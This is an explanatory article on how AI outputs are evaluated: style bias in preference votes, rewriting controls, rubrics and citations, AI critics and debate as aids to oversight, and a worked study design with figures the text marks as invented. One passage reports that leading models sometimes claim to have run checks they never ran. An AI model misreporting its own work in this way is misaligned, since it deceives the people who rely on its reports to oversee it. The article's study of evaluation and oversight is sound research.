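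The formula worked because some models won much more often than others. The judges weren't told which model wrote each description, but a simple word-counting program identified the right one of seven from the text 99.5% of the time. When the researchers trained a judge to ignore both length and the author's usual win rate, its score fell to 50.5, about the same as guessing. This doesn't prove that people cared only about style, because a model that usually wins may describe emotions better, and the correction would remove credit for that too.

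### Rewriting answers and changing style at random

Evaluators can also have a language model rewrite both answers in a common style before raters compare them, as in Si and colleagues' study of research ideas. This can remove differences in qualities that are hard to count, such as confidence and smoothness. But if one model really does explain things more clearly, the rewriting may hide that by making the other model's answer just as clear.

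A rewriter can also change an answer's substance. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in which the rewrite was meant to add only empty words. The original answer said that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version added that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, and that exercise lowers cortisol. A rater who preferred the longer version might have liked the extra information.

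To limit such problems, the same researchers used a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, such as a list, and the second removes it. Raters compare the two rewrites, so the rewriter's habits, such as fixing grammar, affect both versions. The method can't cancel out changes that come with the feature itself. For example, if adding a list always adds a few facts, and the second rewrite removes them, the comparison can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the facts.

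An experiment that randomly decides whether a rater sees the polished or the plain version of an answer can show that style *causes* a change in votes, which a regression on ordinary votes can't do without further assumptions. In ordinary votes, an answer may be long because the question was difficult or because the model knew a lot about the subject, and these things can affect the vote too. A regression can adjust for them only if someone has measured them. Random assignment has no connection with the question, the model's knowledge or anything else, so any difference in votes beyond chance must come from the rewrite.

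The two methods can produce very different results. In Arena's regression, a typical difference in the number of lists was worth about 5 points. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, the models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, which would be a lead of several hundred points on Arena's scale. People favoured the list version about as often as the reward models did.

The true effect in ordinary use is probably in between. People comparing two nearly identical answers have little except format to choose by, and taking the majority of three votes makes any preference look stronger. But Arena's regression may understate the effect by attributing some of the appeal of lists to length.

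### Helping people to check

A detailed rubric replaces "Which answer is better?" with a list of specific questions, such as whether a diagnosis mentions a dangerous alternative. This tells raters what faults to look for, which helped the experts in earlier examples. But raters still need the knowledge to recognise those faults, and Wu and Aji's crowd workers missed errors even when asked only about accuracy. A rubric also covers only what its writers thought of. Epoch AI's tests showed that a model can meet most of the detailed criteria for a task and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

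Sources help raters who open them, but many raters don't, and for them citations are another feature of style that makes an answer look competent. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not support the claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) checked the citations of four AI search engines and found that only 74.5% supported the sentence they were attached to. The answers that seemed most useful tended to have less reliable citations. AI search has improved since then, but a rater still has to follow a link to know whether it is relevant.

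The evidence for giving raters more time is weaker. In Beck and colleagues' study, slower participants found more errors, but they had chosen to work slowly, so time may not have been the cause. Extra time should help most when raters can use it for checks such as running a program or reading a source.

Another approach is to give the rater a critique written by an AI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to find mistakes in code. It caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, and for naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the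 model alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

A critique can be persuasive and wrong, so some researchers have two models argue against each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two models a story and had each defend a different answer to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but could see which of the debaters' quotations from it were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. Wen and colleagues' evaluators did much worse with a single model arguing for its own answer. This may be because no opponent could expose invented evidence, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

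That result may not apply to most open-ended work. The judges chose between two fixed answers, one of them correct, and the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate was better than having the judge answer alone when only the debaters could see a text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. A dispute over which of two business plans is better usually resembles the second case.

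### Judging the result

Style has the least influence when the judge uses the work instead of reading about it. In November 2026, Arena published a method called *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, in which AI agents evaluate an application by operating it. When Arena trained a model with these agents' verdicts as the only reward, the model's score rose by 50 points, enough to beat the earlier version about 57% of the time. People's votes on applications therefore at least partly reflect whether the applications work.

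*Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes from people who judged how 12 AI agents carried out tasks on a computer. Correctness influenced their votes most, but people also favoured agents that interacted well with them and corrected their own mistakes, even when those agents completed no more of the work. This preference is partly reasonable, since an agent that asks before deleting a file is better to work with.

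An automatic check of the result can be wrong too. Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, had AI models decide from screenshots whether an agent had finished a task on a Mac. Across 1,260 tasks that people had labelled, the models were at most 73% accurate. A screenshot may show a message that a file has been saved but not the file's contents. Evaluators can't rely on the agent's own report instead, because Arena found in October 2026 that even the leading models sometimes claim to have run checks they never ran.

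Testing is also slower and more expensive for more open-ended tasks, as Si and colleagues' study of research ideas showed. Some results depend partly on luck, as when a good business plan fails because a competitor cuts its prices. Tests also miss whatever the tester didn't try, so an application that works in a demonstration may still leak its users' passwords.

### A worked design

Suppose an association of small businesses wants to know which of two models, A or B, writes better memos on how to collect an unpaid invoice. Details such as court fees and legal deadlines are easy to check, but no program can score the advice as a whole.

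The association collects 800 real requests from its members and has each model answer all of them. A third model, unrelated to A or B, rewrites every memo in a polished style, with headings and confident professional wording, and then rewrites that version in plain paragraphs of about the same length. A computer randomly assigns 200 requests to each of four pairings and randomises which memo appears on the left. Forty solicitors and credit controllers, who don't know which models wrote the memos, each judge 20 pairs, five from each pairing.

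These results are invented:

| A's memo | B's memo | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 56% |
| Polished | Polished | 56% |
| Polished | Plain | 66% |
| Plain | Polished | 46% |

The association then fits a simple formula:

log-odds that A wins = d + s × (A's polish − B's polish)

Polish equals 1 for a polished memo and 0 for a plain one, d is A's advantage when the styles match, and s is the advantage polish gives either model. The results imply that d is 0.24, or about 42 points on a leaderboard scale, and s is 0.42, or about 73 points. If A normally wrote polished memos and B plain ones, an ordinary comparison would put A 115 points ahead, and nearly two thirds of that lead would come from style.

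With 800 comparisons, the association has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if A wins 55% of the time when the styles match. The margin of error would be about ±25 points for d and ±35 for s. About 200 comparisons would be enough to detect a 60% win rate, but detecting a 52% win rate would take nearly 5,000. Having several people judge the same pair makes the verdict on that pair more reliable, but the extra judgements don't count as extra pairs. The margins will be wider if the judges' tastes differ a lot.

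The first check, before voting starts, is on the rewriter. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which memo compares each rewrite with the original and lists any claim that was added, removed or made more certain. If a rewrite has changed a memo's substance, the association corrects that version or drops the whole request. Dropping only the faulty version would leave the groups unequal and undo the benefit of randomising.

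The votes show that the specialists prefer polished memos, but not whether polish makes them miss errors. To find out, the association inserts one serious error, such as the wrong deadline for going to court, into each of 190 extra memos. Half the memos, chosen at random by a computer, are polished and the rest are plain. The specialists mark any errors they find. With 190 memos, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% of errors caught in plain memos to 50% in polished ones. If the specialists catch errors equally often in both, their preference for polish is more likely to be a matter of taste. Another 100 memos without planted errors show how often they raise false alarms.

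An AI fact-checker with web access then checks the claims in the original memos. People check 200 of each model's claims by hand, so the association can work out the checker's error rates for A and B separately and correct the scores.

Rewriting may have hidden a real difference in clarity, so the specialists also compare 200 pairs of memos as the models wrote them. These votes are the best guide to which memos members will like. If A easily wins these comparisons but d is close to zero, its advantage is mostly in presentation, and the association could get much the same benefit by asking B to write differently.

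The specialists' work would take about 380 hours, at 20 minutes for each pair and 10 for each memo with or without a planted error, not counting the checks on rewrites and claims. The association should write down its analysis plan before it sees any votes, including which result will decide between the models.

For 50 of the requests, it can also use closed cases in which it knows what the business did and whether the customer paid. If a memo recommends the step that worked, that is some evidence in its favour. This check can also expose a memo that recommends something known to have failed. But it can't show that an untried recommendation was wrong, because nobody knows what would have happened if the business had followed it.
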